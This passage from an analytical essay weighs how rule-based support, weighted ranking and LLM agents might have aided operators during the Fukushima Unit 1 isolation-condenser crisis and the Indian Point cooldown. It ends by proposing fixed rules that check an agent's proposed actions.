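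Experts can also reason their way to the wrong answer. The American Nuclear Society's *Fukushima Appendix H*, a timeline of the accident, includes the argument that more than two and a half hours without the isolation condenser (IC) should have uncovered the core, and so "probably, IC was working, at least partially." The argument assumes the core was still covered, which nobody knew. An LLM could easily produce the same argument, and a tired engineer might find it convincing.

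The emergency centre also had to decide which reactor to help first. It considered Unit 2 more urgent because it believed that Unit 1's condenser was running. A weighted ranking based on that belief would probably have put Unit 2 first under any sensible weights, because the error would have been in Unit 1's score.

#### Seven minutes with the valve open

At 18:18 some lamps came back on and showed that two outer valves were closed. The crew opened the valves and saw a little steam above the building, but it soon stopped. They closed one valve again at 18:25 because they feared that the tank was short of water and that the pipes might break. TEPCO adds that the crew suspected the inner valves had closed.

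Here a search of the procedures could have quickly shown that the condenser's tank held enough water for about six hours. Even if the condenser had run without a break since 14:52, it would have used less than three and a half hours' worth by 18:18. The crew had found the relevant passage by about 21:30 and reopened the valve. A searchable computer-based procedure or an agent could have found it three hours earlier. A weighted ranking of a broken pipe against lost cooling would also have required the six-hour figure to estimate the danger.

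Finding it sooner would have made little difference to the reactor, because hardly any steam could pass the inner valves. The failure to tell the emergency centre mattered more. The shift supervisor reported that there was little steam and perhaps too little water in the tank, but the person on the telephone took this to mean that the condenser was running and needed a refill. An agent in the emergency centre would have received the same false information. An agent in the control room could have known that the valve was shut only if somebody had typed it in.

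A clear message might have prompted a search for batteries that evening. The diesel fire pump could deliver water at 0.69 megapascals, a tenth of the pressure in the reactor. To lower that pressure, the crew had to open relief valves, which needed 120 volts, the output of ten car batteries in series. Workers were already taking batteries out of vehicles to power the gauges.

Yoshida had also told his staff at 17:12 to consider injecting water with fire engines, which no procedure covered. None of the 12 teams in the emergency centre had that job, and steady injection began only at 05:46 the next morning. An agent that kept a list of orders and flagged those assigned to no one could have helped, but so could a clerk using a whiteboard. The committee thought earlier injection might have slowed the damage, but did not conclude that it would have prevented it.

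### Do language models help most in unforeseen events?

The argument for EvoTaskTree is that language models can respond when written plans don't cover the situation. Fukushima partly supports this. A good response had to combine information about the valve circuit, the tank's capacity, a falling gauge reading and the pipes of the fire-fighting system, and no procedure brought these together. A language model with the right documents could have done so, probably faster than engineers who were dealing with six reactors at once.

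At Fukushima, an agent would have had very little reliable information. The system that normally sent plant data to the emergency centres had lost power, so somebody would have had to enter the few available readings by hand. An agent on site would have needed its own battery, and one off site would have needed a working connection. The video link between Fukushima and Tokyo worked, but it carried the mistaken report about the condenser. Even in the much milder accident at Indian Point, a telephone fault cut off the plant's data link to the NRC for the first few hours.

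The advice would also have been hard to check. At Indian Point, engineers could compare a proposed pressure limit with a technical analysis while the gauges showed a stable plant. At Fukushima, the crew couldn't have looked up the agent's answer in a procedure or confirmed it on the control panel. The most useful advice would have been to check the two vents in the west wall of the reactor building, where a working condenser loudly blows out steam. The crew could have done this without having to trust the agent. It did eventually look for steam, but from a place where it couldn't see the vents.

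So the claim is too broad. Language models may have the most to add in unforeseen events, but that is also when they are most likely to have bad information and when people are least able to catch their errors. They look more useful for unforeseen problems within a familiar accident, like the conflicting limits at Indian Point, where the instruments work and there is time to check.

Replaying Fukushima with a current model wouldn't be a fair test. The model's training data almost certainly includes accounts of the accident, so it may identify the condenser failure from those accounts alone. A fair test would need an invented plant with different equipment and a failure that isn't described anywhere.

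### The three kinds side by side

| | Rule-based support | Weighted ranking | LLM agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of knowledge | Approved procedures and limits | Experts' estimates and people's priorities | Training text and retrieved documents |
| Input | The readings named in the rules | Options, scores and weights | Readings, documents and questions |
| Output | A next step or a warning | A ranked list of options | An explanation, plan or command |
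| Speed | Usually under a second | Instant once people agree on scores and weights, which can take days | Seconds to minutes |
| Repeatability | Same readings, same answer | Same scores and weights, same answer | Can change between runs or with the wording |
| Prior testing | Can cover every branch of a small set of rules | Can confirm the arithmetic, but not scores for a new accident | Can cover only a sample of possible inputs |
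| Value judgements | Built into the limits and priorities | Visible as weights | Usually unstated |
| Outside the planned cases | Stops, or applies a rule that doesn't fit | Needs new options and scores | Still gives an answer, which may be wrong |

### Letting rules check an agent

The obvious combination is to have an agent propose actions and fixed rules check them, as in the KAERI and Carnegie Mellon designs. At Indian Point, the most useful rule would have checked the measured cooling rate as well as the plan. The cooling-rate check could have stopped a bad cooldown early, whether an operator or an agent had chosen the valve setting, and it wouldn't have depended on the slow simulator.

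Rule-based software could also have checked a proposed change to the procedure. The company eventually allowed residual heat removal below 370 pounds per square inch and lowered the limit for stopping the pumps to 300. Software can confirm that this leaves a usable range between 300 and 370, but an engineer still has to check that 370 is safe for the equipment, because the two numbers don't show that.

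At Fukushima, the same kind of check could have blocked good advice. After the tsunami, KAERI's feasibility gate would have marked almost everything in Unit 1 as unavailable, including the relief valves that the crew needed to open with car batteries. When readings are missing, the gate should still block the agent's commands but pass its suggestions to a person, clearly marked as unconfirmed.

Even without AI, it could also have helped to have a rule that a cooling system is treated as failed until somebody has evidence that it is working. This rule would have applied to Unit 1's condenser from 15:37. It would also have applied to Unit 2, whose cooling system was actually running, so the emergency centre would have had two reactors to rescue and not enough people or batteries. The falling water level at Unit 1 would then have been a good reason to start there.
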